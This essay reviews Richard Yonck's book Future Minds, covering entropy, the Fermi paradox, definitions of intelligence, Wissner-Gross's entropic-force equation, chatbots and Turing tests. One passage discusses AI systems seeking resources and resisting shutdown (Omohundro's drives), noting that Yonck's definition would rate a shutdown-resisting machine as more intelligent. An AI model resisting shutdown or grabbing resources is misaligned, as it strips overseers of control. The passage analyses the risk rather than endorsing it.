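# Richard Yonck's Future Minds (2020): its account of intelligence, its forecasts and its reception

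## The book and its argument that the universe tends towards intelligence

*Future Minds* (2020) is a popular science book by the Seattle futurist Richard Yonck. Yonck treats intelligence as much older and broader than the human brain. On his account, it grew out of physics, developed in living things and is now passing into technology. He asks whether that growth was inevitable. He also makes forecasts for the coming decades and for the last ages of the universe.

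Yonck works as a speaker and adviser at Intelligent Future Consulting. He told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that most futurists speak of futures in the plural (possible, probable and preferable) because present choices affect which one happens. As a boy he took radios and televisions apart in the garage, according to Porchlight Books' *Richard Yonck*. He told Steve Fisher in the 2026 podcast episode *The Mind at the End of the Universe with Richard Yonck* that he came to futures work through science writing, including physics articles for *Scientific American*. His previous book, *Heart of the Machine*, was about machines that respond to human emotion. He has since written a thriller, *Mindstock*.

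Arcade, an imprint of Skyhorse, published *Future Minds* in spring 2020. The bookseller Adlibris dates the e-book 17 March, and Library Supply dates the hardback 1 April. The table of contents at Barnes & Noble lists nineteen chapters in three parts: "Deep Past" has six chapters (about 94 pages), "Twenty-First Century" has seven (130 pages), and "Deep Future" has six (108 pages). About three-fifths of the text is therefore outside the part on the present century, although Yonck told Fisher that the book is about the future of artificial intelligence.

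The book has a long lead-in because it draws on Big History, an approach that tells human history as part of the history of the universe, starting at the Big Bang. Yonck told Fisher that people usually measure intelligence against themselves and, to a lesser extent, other animals, and that humans are "one small little data point" among its possible forms. He similarly rejects the label "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches human ability across most mental tasks, because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. Debates about AI also often use the term "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human mental ability.

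In the preface Yonck gives humans a second name, *Homo tempus*, or "time man". In an interview with John Hawkins for the magazine *CounterPunch*, he traced the name to the psychologist Endel Tulving, who proposed that people have "autonoetic consciousness", an extension of the memory for personal events that lets them place themselves mentally in the past or the future. Yonck thinks this ability drove early tool use, since a person who can picture tomorrow's hunt has a reason to sharpen a stone today. He uses the name to describe a mental skill, not to propose a new species.

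### From the second law to minds

Entropy is a measure of disorder. More exactly, it grows with the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula is S = k ln W, where W is that number and k is a constant. A hundred coins can lie all heads up in only one way but half heads and half tails in about 10²⁹ ways, so shaking a tray of coins that are all heads up disorders them and practically never does the reverse. The second law of thermodynamics generalises this to say that entropy never decreases over time in an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings.

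Cells and brains look like exceptions. Yonck described them to Fisher as little pockets of complexity that develop "against all odds" in a universe that tears complexity apart. But none of these pockets is isolated, a point that *Book Reviewed* (2020), a reader's blog review, reports from the book itself. The law applies to the system and its surroundings together:

ΔS(system) + ΔS(surroundings) ≥ 0

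The first term can be negative if the second is large enough. When a freezer makes ice, it releases more heat into the kitchen than it removes from the water. Earth similarly absorbs sunlight from a surface at about 5,800 kelvin and radiates roughly the same amount of energy back to space at about 255 kelvin. Radiation carries entropy in proportion to its energy divided by its temperature, so Earth emits more than twenty times as much entropy as it absorbs. Living things can therefore create a great deal of order while total entropy still increases.

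"Against all odds" is therefore a poor description. It also fits poorly with the stronger claim that *Book Reviewed* finds in the book, that entropy helps to produce intelligence. On this account, competition and thermodynamics favour systems that keep their future freedom of action, meaning the range of futures still open to them. Yonck takes this idea from the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross, who expressed it as an equation.

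Yonck also draws on the historical record, describing to Fisher a build-up in stages from the Big Bang to "proto-life", then to life, then to increasingly complex life. What happens between stages is called emergence, the appearance in a whole system of properties that its parts lack on their own. In *Emergence*, Frederick Turner (2024) cites a survey by H. L. Morowitz that lists 28 cases, from the Big Bang to civilisation. Turner adds that there is no theory of emergence. This matters for Yonck's argument because a list of past cases gives no rule for when the next will occur, or whether it has to occur at all.

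Technology continues the series. Yonck told Hawkins that making stone tools altered the human nervous system and prepared the way for language, and that cooking probably supplied nutrients for a growing brain. In this view, people and their tools have always shaped each other, and AI is a late product of the same process. *Book Reviewed* gives the conclusion that intelligence is "perhaps" one manifestation of a universal process that depends on chance at first and later becomes able to direct itself.

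The physics does not support the last step, from "this happened" to "this was bound to happen". The second law is an inequality, so it rules out some histories but does not determine which of the others will occur. A hurricane dissipates energy very well without a mind, and bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years without a brain. A universe with only stars, storms and microbes would also obey the second law.

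Some of Yonck's own remarks suggest that the rise of intelligence was not inevitable. He told Fisher that every creature has exactly the intelligence its ecological niche requires, and that humans "happen to be fortunate enough" to occupy what the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the cognitive niche. If this was luck, it might not have happened. He also told Hawkins that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to predict what it will do next, which makes a forecast that runs from particles to minds harder to defend.

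Yonck uses a better form of argument for technology. He pointed out to Hawkins that several people invented calculus, the light bulb and television at about the same time, and concluded that an invention will almost surely follow once the conditions are in place. Independent repetition is evidence for this kind of claim, and Earth offers some for minds, since octopuses and crows evolved problem-solving separately from apes. But we have only one example each of the start and end of the chain, because all known life descends from a common ancestor and only one species has built a radio telescope.

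Sean Carroll reports in *Michael Wong on Information, Function, and the Origin of Life* that Wong, an astrobiologist, is writing a book with Robert Hazen called *A Missing Law: Evolution, Information, and the Inevitability of Cosmic Complexity*. Judging by the title, they think complexity is inevitable, which is a weaker claim than Yonck's about intelligence, and that physics needs an additional law to explain it.

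### Whether anyone else is out there

If the universe tends towards intelligence, other planets ought to have produced it too. Yonck subtitled his first chapter "Or, Where Is Everybody?", after a question that the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. The Fermi paradox is that, with so many stars, we would expect many civilisations, yet we have seen no sign of any.

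Yonck's history is imprecise here, though the slips do not affect the argument about aliens. He credits Fermi with calculating the odds, but Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, writes that nobody knows what calculations Fermi made, if any, and that the question was virtually unknown until 1975. Yonck also states that Fermi won the 1938 Nobel Prize for the nuclear reactor. The prize was for his work on radioactive elements produced by neutron bombardment and on the reactions that slow neutrons cause, and his team did not build the first reactor until 1942.

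Yonck thinks humanity is very unlikely to be alone. People who are confident of this usually rely on the mediocrity principle, which *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Fermi Paradox* (2016) explains as the idea that nothing about our place in the galaxy is special, so whatever produced life here should be common. *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI* (2019), on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, more cautiously argues that our existence proves the galaxy can host intelligence but doesn't show whether it does so anywhere else.

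The standard tool for the question is the Drake equation, N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L, where N is the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) replaced the usual single guess for each factor with a range that reflects how uncertain its value is.

| Factor | Meaning | Range in Sandberg and colleagues' model |
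| --- | --- | --- |
| R* | New stars per year | 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per system with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Share of those on which life starts | Close to 0 up to 1, from a rate uncertain by about 200 orders of magnitude |
| f_i | Share of those on which intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Share of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
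| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Almost all the uncertainty is in f_l. Sandberg and colleagues write it as 1 − e^(−λVt), where λ is the rate at which life starts per unit of volume and time, V is the volume of suitable chemical material and t is the time available. They put the uncertainty in t at a factor of about a thousand, and in V at twenty orders of magnitude or more. The uncertainty in λ is far larger, because the time a random search needs to find a working molecule grows exponentially with the molecule's size. They deliberately made their own case harder by centring the resulting range on one origin of life per habitable planet.

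Their toy example multiplies nine factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Using the best single guess of 0.1 for each factor gives a product of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 expected civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when each factor is drawn at random from its range and the calculation is repeated many times, the galaxy is empty in 21% of the runs, because a few low draws can make the whole product very small. The first calculation produced a paradox because it treated guesses as known values.

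With the real factors, the model gives an average N of 27 million but a median of 0.32. Before considering any observations, Sandberg and colleagues estimate a 52% probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38% probability that it is alone in the observable universe. Taking into account that nobody has seen any aliens raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%. The low ends come from radio searches of nearby stars, which have covered very little, and the high ends come from the absence of any settlement of the galaxy, which is much stronger evidence if interstellar travel is feasible.

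To account for the silence, Yonck imagines alien minds in the form of jellyfish or a planet-wide root network, and suggests that a space probe might miss them. This is a fair point about detection, and Sandberg and colleagues allow for it. In their model, a chance that humans systematically fail to recognise aliens moves the probabilities back towards their values before anyone looked. If humans always failed to recognise aliens, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe would return to 38%, which is still far too high to call being alone "very unlikely".

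N counts only detectable civilisations, so one could object that it leaves out other intelligent species. But Sandberg and colleagues also ran the model with every factor except f_l at the most optimistic value in the literature, which amounts to counting nearly every intelligent species. They still found a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The answer depends on how easily life starts, which is an early step in Yonck's argument that intelligence is inevitable. His confidence about aliens relies on that step, so it cannot be used to support the argument.

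The weak spot in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* is its enormously wide range for f_l, which its three authors set by judgement. When they instead used other researchers' published values for each factor, in different combinations, the probability of being alone fell to 30% for the galaxy and 10% for the observable universe. Those figures make Yonck's view roughly defensible for the universe as a whole, but not for the galaxy.

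There is also a dispute over what life on Earth proves. Sandberg and colleagues rely on Brandon Carter's argument that observers can only find themselves on a planet where life began, so the fact that it began here is little evidence of how easily life starts. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises a rebuttal by Whitmire, who thinks the probabilities should be those that held before the event. Someone who has seen a coin land heads N times in a row, and wants to know whether it has two heads, should compare the probability of that run with a fair coin, (1/2)^N, with its certainty with a two-headed one. By the same reasoning, life on Earth favours the view that life starts easily. If Whitmire is right, this would help Yonck a good deal. The coin analogy is less convincing if there are very many planets, since life could then be rare and still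 start somewhere, and any observers would find themselves where it did. The 2026 paper itself allows that the probability of life starting may be tiny.

As Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) explains, David Kipping and Geraint Lewis approach f_l through an old thought experiment about dropping an unknown compound into many vessels of water. The compound will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in hardly any, and it would be odd if it dissolved in half. By the same reasoning, the universe is probably either full of life or nearly empty. Yonck describes a universe full of life, but he needs further evidence to prefer it to a nearly empty one.

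The most recent work makes the silence less informative than either side has tended to assume. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, object that the Drake equation ignores distance and timing. They model each habitable planet as moving at random between four stages (no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age"), and compute the chance that a signal from any of them would have reached Earth during the 65 years in which humans could have received one. They think a detection range of hundreds of light years is generous. At the stellar density they use, a sphere 500 light years in radius contains about 2.1 million stars, a tiny fraction of the galaxy. Even when habitable planets are common, the median chance of contact across their simulations is below 42%, and it drops below 6% if planets typically need about 4.5 billion years to reach a Space Age, as Earth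 did. A short detectable phase would lower the odds further; Centauri Dreams' *Cellular Cosmic Isolation* (2026) considers one of only 50 to 200 years. So Yonck can hold that the galaxy is inhabited and explain the silence without appealing to jellyfish. But Spahn and Teufl assume the rates at which life arises and advances, and their result doesn't establish how many planets are inhabited.

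## How the book defines intelligence

Yonck told Fisher that he had wanted to write about the nature of intelligence for about twenty years. In chapter 1 he reviews other people's definitions before choosing one. He first broadens the usual idea of intelligence with a comparison to ants, and then with stones that turn out to be computers housing a trillion virtual lives, which an explorer looking for movement, speech or tools would miss.

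The stones are also hard to classify under most definitions of intelligence, including Yonck's. Nearly all of these definitions concern how a system deals with its surroundings. The stones do nothing to their surroundings, but the people simulated inside them may interact with one another all day. A definition may therefore count the simulated people as intelligent but not the stone, so we have to choose which system we are assessing before we apply it.

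Yonck separates intelligence from consciousness in the same chapter. He holds that anything conscious is intelligent, but that something intelligent need not be conscious. The second claim lets him call a machine intelligent without settling whether it feels anything, which is useful because he doubted in his conversation with Fisher that anyone would ever know for sure. The first claim is harder to defend. A patient under light anaesthesia might feel pain but be unable to solve any problem or act on the feeling. Yonck could reply that even this patient's body responds to its environment, but by that standard every living thing is intelligent and the claim rules out very little.

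### Adaptation and goals

Yonck's list begins with an encyclopedia definition. Encyclopedias usually define intelligence in terms of adaptation. *Britannica*, for example, has described it as adapting effectively to the environment by changing oneself, changing the environment or moving to a new one.

The next three definitions, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the computer scientist David Fogel and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, all involve goals. Kurzweil defines intelligence as making the best use of limited resources, including time, to reach goals. Fogel defines it as adapting behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments, and Goertzel as achieving complex goals in complex environments. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter condensed more than seventy definitions into one, which *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) quotes: "an agent's ability to achieve goals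 in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter also turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment that gives rewards, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. The sum includes every environment a computer could simulate. No procedure can calculate K in general, so researchers can only approximate the score.

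V depends on rewards that someone has to specify. This is harmless when engineers are comparing machines, but awkward in a history that starts at the Big Bang, when there was nobody to set a goal. Matuschak's notes *Rich Sutton* summarise how Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning from rewards, addressed the related question of whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything. He adopted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps us understand its behaviour. On that view, goals depend partly on an observer, and there may have been no observers for most of cosmic history.

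A line usually credited to Stephen Hawking defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to change, again without mentioning goals. Yonck objects that a thermometer also "adapts to change". Stephen Wolfram writes on Wolfram Science, the website of his book *A New Kind of Science*, that even a fluid flowing around an object adapts, in the sense that it minimises the energy it dissipates. He guesses that no general definition exists, and that any workable one will be tied to particular details of human intelligence. Yonck treats humans as one example among many, so he needs a definition that doesn't depend on those details.

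### Wissner-Gross's equation

Jeff Robbins, in Technology and Society's *The Intelligence Factor* (2022), reports that Yonck "settles on" a definition from Wissner-Gross and gives page 18 for it: intelligence acts to maximise future freedom of action. This requires neither a reward nor a stated goal. The short form of the equation behind it is

F = T∇Sτ

Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer set out the full version in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). They started from the ordinary entropic forces of physics. A stretched rubber band, for instance, pulls back largely because its long molecules have many more ways to be coiled than to be straight. Wissner-Gross and Freer considered a system's possible future paths instead of its possible present arrangements.

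Sτ is the causal path entropy, a measure of how many different paths a system could follow into the future from its present state. Its formula is Sτ = −k Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each path and k is Boltzmann's constant. The 2013 paper uses an integral instead of the sum because real paths vary continuously. If there are W equally likely paths, the formula reduces to Sτ = k ln W, which is Boltzmann's formula except that W counts possible futures instead of arrangements.

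The subscript τ is the horizon, or how far ahead the paths run. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which the entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises. T sets how strongly the system tends in that direction. Wissner-Gross and Freer call it the causal path temperature, but it is a model parameter rather than a measurable temperature. F is the resulting push. It is zero if the horizon is zero, if the system and its environment are fully deterministic, or if the dynamics are the same everywhere, so that the entropy is the same at every position.

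A simple example of the equation is a walker in a corridor of five cells who must step left or right at each turn. From cell 1, against the wall, the walker must step to cell 2 and can then step to 1 or 3, so there are two possible two-step paths. Cell 2 has three (2-1-2, 2-3-2 and 2-3-4), and cell 3, in the middle, has four. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies the theory to moving groups, treats all available paths as equally likely. On that assumption, and with k set to 1, the entropies are ln 2 (0.69), ln 3 (1.10) and ln 4 (1.39). Cells 4 and 5 mirror cells 2 and 1, so the force points to the centre from both sides. It is stronger at the wall, where one step inwards adds 0.41 to the entropy, than next to the centre, where one step adds 0.29.

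Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems and added the force to some of the moving parts:

- **A particle in a box** went to the centre, as in the corridor. Ordinary diffusion would have left its most likely position where it started.
- **A cart with a hanging pole** swung the pole up and balanced it, although the force acted only on the cart. From upright, the cart needs little energy to send the pole to any other angle.
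- **A large disk**, standing in for an animal, could not fit into a tube that held a small disk. It knocked another small disk into the tube, which freed the first one. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare this to tool use in chimpanzees and crows.
- **Two disks in separate compartments** lined up and pushed down together on the two handles of a string. This pulled a third disk within reach. The starting positions were uneven, so the two had to coordinate their timing.

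These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong enough to overcome the system's own energy and the horizon was long enough. For the pole, the horizon had to be longer than the time it takes to swing through a semicircle. Wissner-Gross and Freer believed that no simple physical process had passed such animal tests before, and suggested that the force might be the basis of a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour.

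The simulations do show that a push towards more possible futures can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. But calculating that push requires working out where each move could lead. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real animal or machine could do this by sampling possible futures from a learned model of its world. Learning that model and predicting with it are a large part of what people usually mean by intelligence, so the equation describes how a mind might use its predictions but doesn't explain how it makes them.

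### Objections and replies

The physicist Hilbert Kappen made the most technical objection in *Comment* (2013). He split the entropy of a path into the contributions of its steps, S = s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + …, and showed that in a system of this type each contribution depends only on the size of the random noise at that step. If the noise is the same everywhere, every starting point has the same path entropy, so the gradient is zero and there is no force.

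Suppose instead that a walker who steps into a wall bounces back and stays in the same cell. Every step now has two possible outcomes, so each of the five cells has four two-step paths and an entropy of ln 4. Because the entropy is the same in every cell, no force pushes the walker towards the centre. The force in the first version came entirely from deleting the moves into the wall.

Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation gives zero probability to paths that leave the permitted region, which resembles the first corridor. Kappen points out that the collisions in their examples are elastic, which resembles the second corridor. He accepts that hidden variables might make the theory work for the two animal puzzles, but not for the particle or the pole. In continuous time the path entropy becomes infinite, and a finite version requires a reference motion that the 2013 paper does not specify. Wissner-Gross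 and Freer appear not to have published a reply. The objection does not rule out a repaired theory, but it means that the published equation does not explain the simplest of the published results.

Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, complained mainly that he had already published similar relations between force and entropy in 2004. He also called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

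The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the whole project in a *New Yorker* article reposted by the blog phymath999 (2014). They called the physics "make-believe" because a real gas particle is equally likely to be anywhere in its box over time, and no law of nature makes an unaided cart balance a pole. They also argued that intelligent creatures often close off options. An ape offered grapes or cucumbers takes the grapes instead of waiting forever to keep the choice open, and people deliberately give up alternatives when they marry.

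Marcus and Davis also disputed that the behaviour emerged without a goal. Wissner-Gross had told Inside Science that the software "self-determines what its own objective is", and made a similar claim in Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*. The researchers chose the objects, the tube, the horizon and which disk to push. Marcus and Davis replied that these choices determine whether the right behaviour appears. I find this persuasive for the tool puzzle, where reaching the trapped disk was the main way to open up new possible futures.

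The science writer Philip Ball first defended the work, but later conceded in *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013) that he "may have spoken too hastily". He still considered the paper interesting and soberly presented, and thought Marcus and Davis were mainly attacking the larger claims in a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up. Ball's view is partly fair, but the paper's "potentially universal" model is already a large claim to base on four simulations.

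Later researchers have kept the idea as a rule for designing agents. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes agents that navigate by following the gradient of causal path entropy, and cites work in which populations of such agents form spatial patterns. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) proposes that a major goal of intelligence is to "occupy path space", and that food and other rewards are means of staying able to move and act. Because this is a theory of motivation, it does not require a new force of nature. It counts the variety of an agent's actions as well as the variety of states it reaches, and includes a method for calculating the best policy.

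Yonck's cosmic argument needs more than a design rule, because it starts before there were any agents to design. *Maximal Algorithmic Caliber and Algorithmic Causal Network Inference* (2020) identifies a similar gap in another theory built on paths. That theory's principle would be "just as true for an unintelligent system", so something further, such as goals, is needed to distinguish intelligent systems.

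### Yonck's own definition

Yonck adds to Wissner-Gross's formula by defining intelligence as an emergent system's ability to respond to its environment so as to "improve its conditions, perpetuate itself and maximize its future freedom of action". The website Conversational Leadership credits this definition to *Future Minds* but gives no page number. The early stone tools in the book fit all three parts of this definition. Technology and Society quotes Yonck's date of 3.4 million years ago for the oldest edged tools, made by *Australopithecus afarensis*, whose brain was about a third the size of ours. Robbins explains that a sharp edge let these ancestors butcher carcasses, eat new foods and move into new territory.

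Yonck's definition also excludes the thermometer. The liquid in the tube responds to the temperature, but the response does nothing to improve the thermometer's conditions or keep it in existence. His definition is better than Hawking's here because it depends on what the response does for the system.

A bacterium easily meets the definition. *E. coli* swims towards sugar, which improves its conditions, and then divides. The horizon τ matters for some other species, which turn into dormant spores when food runs out. A spore can do almost nothing over the next hour, but over the next year it may have far more possible futures than a cell that kept swimming and starved. This result fits Yonck's view that every creature has the intelligence its niche requires.

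The chess program is harder to fit in because winning does not improve its conditions or help it survive, even though it may beat every human alive. Wissner-Gross's formula seems to suit it better, but does not explain why it would checkmate its opponent. In his TEDx talk, Wissner-Gross said that the best Go programs of the time tried to maximise their future options, and good chess players do value mobility. But a program that only kept its own moves available would avoid being mated but would also put off mating its opponent, because checkmate ends the game. A good player uses its options as a means of winning and gives them up at checkmate. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes this relationship correctly, saying that an AI can pursue its aims more effectively by maximising its options.

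Under Yonck's definition, a bacterium is intelligent but a chess program is not, which is odd for a book he describes as being about the future of artificial intelligence. He could count the programmers, who improve and copy programs that play well, as part of the system, but then the intelligence would be partly theirs.

Someone who dies to save others fails every condition, at least as an individual. Treating the family or the group as the system could avoid this, but it brings back the problem of the stones. Another option is to follow the physics rather than Yonck's wording. Yonck refers to a system's own future freedom of action, whereas Wissner-Gross and Freer count the future paths of everything in the simulated world, which is why freeing the small disk counts as a gain for the large one. By their measure, a sacrifice that saves five people might score well, but so might opening every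 cage in a zoo, since that also adds to the variety of possible futures. Neither Yonck's version nor theirs explains why the rescuer acted intelligently, if we think so. A goal-based definition can, because the rescuer achieved the goal of saving the five.

AI safety researchers consider it hazardous for machines to seek more options. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system may seek resources and resist shutdown even if nobody asked it to. Robbins reports that the book cites one of them, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, on four drives of self-improving AI: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. At least two of these drives are close to the conditions in Yonck's definition, so by that definition a machine that accepts being shut down would count as less intelligent, other things being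 equal, than one that resists. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a system can be very capable without valuing its own survival, though it might still protect itself to reach some other goal.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, also derives intelligence from evolution in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He starts with computation, which he considers central to every living system, following an idea John von Neumann had around 1950. According to the Berkman Klein Center's talk summary, *What Is Intelligence?*, the main process is symbiogenesis, in which separate living things join to form a new one. Partners have to model each other, and merging makes them both better at modelling and harder to model. This can make intelligence grow rapidly, which he connects with the larger brains of highly social animals.

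Like Yonck, Agüera y Arcas puts life, brains and AI in one continuing series. His account gives cooperation a larger role and offers a mechanism for the growth of foresight, which Wissner-Gross's equation assumes. It also has some experimental support from computer simulations of artificial life, in which lifelike processes arose from randomness. They also disagree about current machines. Yonck rejects the label "artificial general intelligence", while Agüera y Arcas told MIT's Poggio Lab that he finds it "extremely confusing" when people deny that today's models have general intelligence.

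## The minds it surveys: chatbots, augmented humans, superintelligence and uploads

The book's middle part opens with chapter 7, "Chatbots and the Illusion of Awareness", in which Yonck describes judging the November 2017 final of the Alexa Prize at Amazon's Seattle headquarters. The prize was a $2.5 million contest for university teams to build "socialbots", programs that chat with people through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. More than a hundred teams from 22 countries applied, Amazon accepted fifteen, and three reached the final.

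The final had three rounds, each with a new human talker and three new judges. The judges listened through headphones without knowing which team had built the program. Each had a button to press if the conversation became too repetitive or nonsensical, and the second press ended the conversation. To win $1 million for its university, a team had to last twenty minutes with two of the three talkers and earn an average score of 4 out of 5 from the judges.

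Sounding Board, from the University of Washington, won the final and $500,000 with conversations with the judges that averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds. Its average score was 3.17, according to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020). *Conversational AI* (2018) reports that half of the finalists' conversations with ordinary Alexa users that year ended within 1 minute 53 seconds. Shortly before the final, about one in nine of the finalists' replies was still incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate.

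### The illusion of awareness

Yonck was impressed by the socialbots, but he warns readers against trusting that reaction. His main example is ELIZA, the first chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum completed at MIT in 1966. ELIZA finds cue words in what a person types, swaps the pronouns and puts the result into a prepared sentence. If a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here, the program changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you" and produces a question about whether it matters to her that he did, although it contains no information about boyfriends. Weizenbaum wanted to show how superficial such exchanges were, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program alone.

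Yonck explains this with *The Media Equation*, a book in which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford argue that people treat computers and television much as they treat each other. He told Fisher that the habit probably helped our ancestors survive, because someone who mistakes a stick for a snake loses little by walking around it.

Yonck concludes that fooling a person is a poor measure of machine intelligence. This counts against the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for human in conversation. He also forecasts that chatbots and voice assistants are "destined to become essential user interfaces", because people accept them so readily as partners. Yonck places them at the end of a series that began with punch cards and continued with typed commands and the mouse, with each step making computers easier to use.

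The forecast came true, but people's readiness can't be the main reason. ELIZA's users had plenty of it in 1966, yet for the next half-century people ran their computers mostly by typing commands and clicking on icons. Judging by the Alexa figures, goodwill runs out quickly when a program can't say much.

No team ever won the contest's grand prize. Amazon announced that a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, had won the fifth edition in 2023, but that no team had met the twenty-minute standard. *Advancing open domain dialog* reports a best average user rating of 3.50 out of 5 that year, against 3.45 for the 2017 finalists. The longest tenth of conversations lasted at least 9 minutes 8 seconds, up from 8 minutes 8 seconds. Users may have become harder to please, so these figures probably understate how much the programs improved.

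Amazon then renamed its student competition the Amazon Nova AI Challenge and changed its subject to secure AI-assisted programming (Czech Technical University, 2025). The university's Alquist team, one of the three finalists in 2017, now enters it with software that writes code. Entries in the 2026 edition have to plan, make and check changes across large software projects by themselves, according to CIIRC CTU, the university's informatics institute.

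Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, achieved what the socialbots could not. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), summarizing a report by the newsletter Big Technology. About 250 million of them used its voice features, which include plain dictation. Users can now interrupt the voice models, which also make small listening noises, whereas the 2017 socialbots took turns. People sent ChatGPT about a fifth as many search-like queries as they sent Google. Conversation is therefore an essential interface, as Yonck predicted, but most of it is typed, and it has not replaced the search box.

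### Passing the Turing test

Language models have also passed the Turing test, which Yonck distrusts. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. Some models received only minimal instructions, while others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

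| Machine | Share of games in which the judge took it for the human |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A judge who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time, so judges took GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human more often than they took the real person. Much of this supports Yonck. Adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it more intelligent. ELIZA, by then almost sixty years old, did about as well as GPT-4o. Judges mostly cited writing style and the flow of the conversation, and seldom knowledge or reasoning. Some correctly identified the human because that person didn't know something any AI should know, so a machine has to hide some of its knowledge to pass.

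But gullibility does not explain the whole result. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to measure how easily people mistake a simple program for a human, and both models with personas did far better than ELIZA. They could keep up a consistent character through questions nobody had prepared them for, which is a real ability, though narrower than the one Turing had in mind.

The tests also lasted only five minutes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that these results come from brief text chats with strangers, and that judges who know language models tend to detect them better. Jones and Bergen looked for this effect in their own data and found nothing consistent across their two groups of judges. The most successful judges said something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its instructions, but few people thought to try this.

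Yonck still has a low opinion of what happens inside these systems. He told Fisher that all they do is use statistics to reflect back what people have put on the web over thirty years. That leaves out part of their training, since developers also train models by rewarding good answers. He also thinks AI lacks the experience of a child, who learns physics and relationships by moving around and dealing with other people.

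### Whether anyone could prove that a machine is conscious

People's habit of seeing minds everywhere makes their impressions weak evidence that a chatbot is aware. It does not show that the chatbot is unaware, since people who see minds too readily can still be right in a particular case. Yonck mostly respects this distinction. He told Fisher that nobody can directly observe even another person's experience. We assume other people have experiences because they belong to our species and we know our own case, and this reasoning gets weaker with animals and weaker still with machines.

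He connects the difficulty with what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why seeing a colour feels like something when light falling on a robot's sensor presumably does not. If a machine ever did become conscious, Yonck thinks people would have created either "our overlords" or "slaves", with almost nothing in between. But the law already treats animals as a middle case, since many countries forbid cruelty to them without giving them a vote or treating every owner as a slaveholder. Yonck told Fisher that Springer would publish his paper on AI personhood later in 2026, but it does not appear to have come out by early December.

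Scientists disagree about today's systems partly because they disagree about what consciousness requires. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reviews the main theories in *AI and Consciousness*. According to global workspace theory, roughly, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's leading advocates, and two collaborators argued in 2017 that a few changes could make a self-driving car conscious. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and Schwitzgebel writes that it implies some current AI is slightly conscious.

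The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism. He therefore thinks conscious AI is unlikely on present trends, but more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. A behavioural test cannot settle this dispute, because a machine could behave the same way whichever theory is right.

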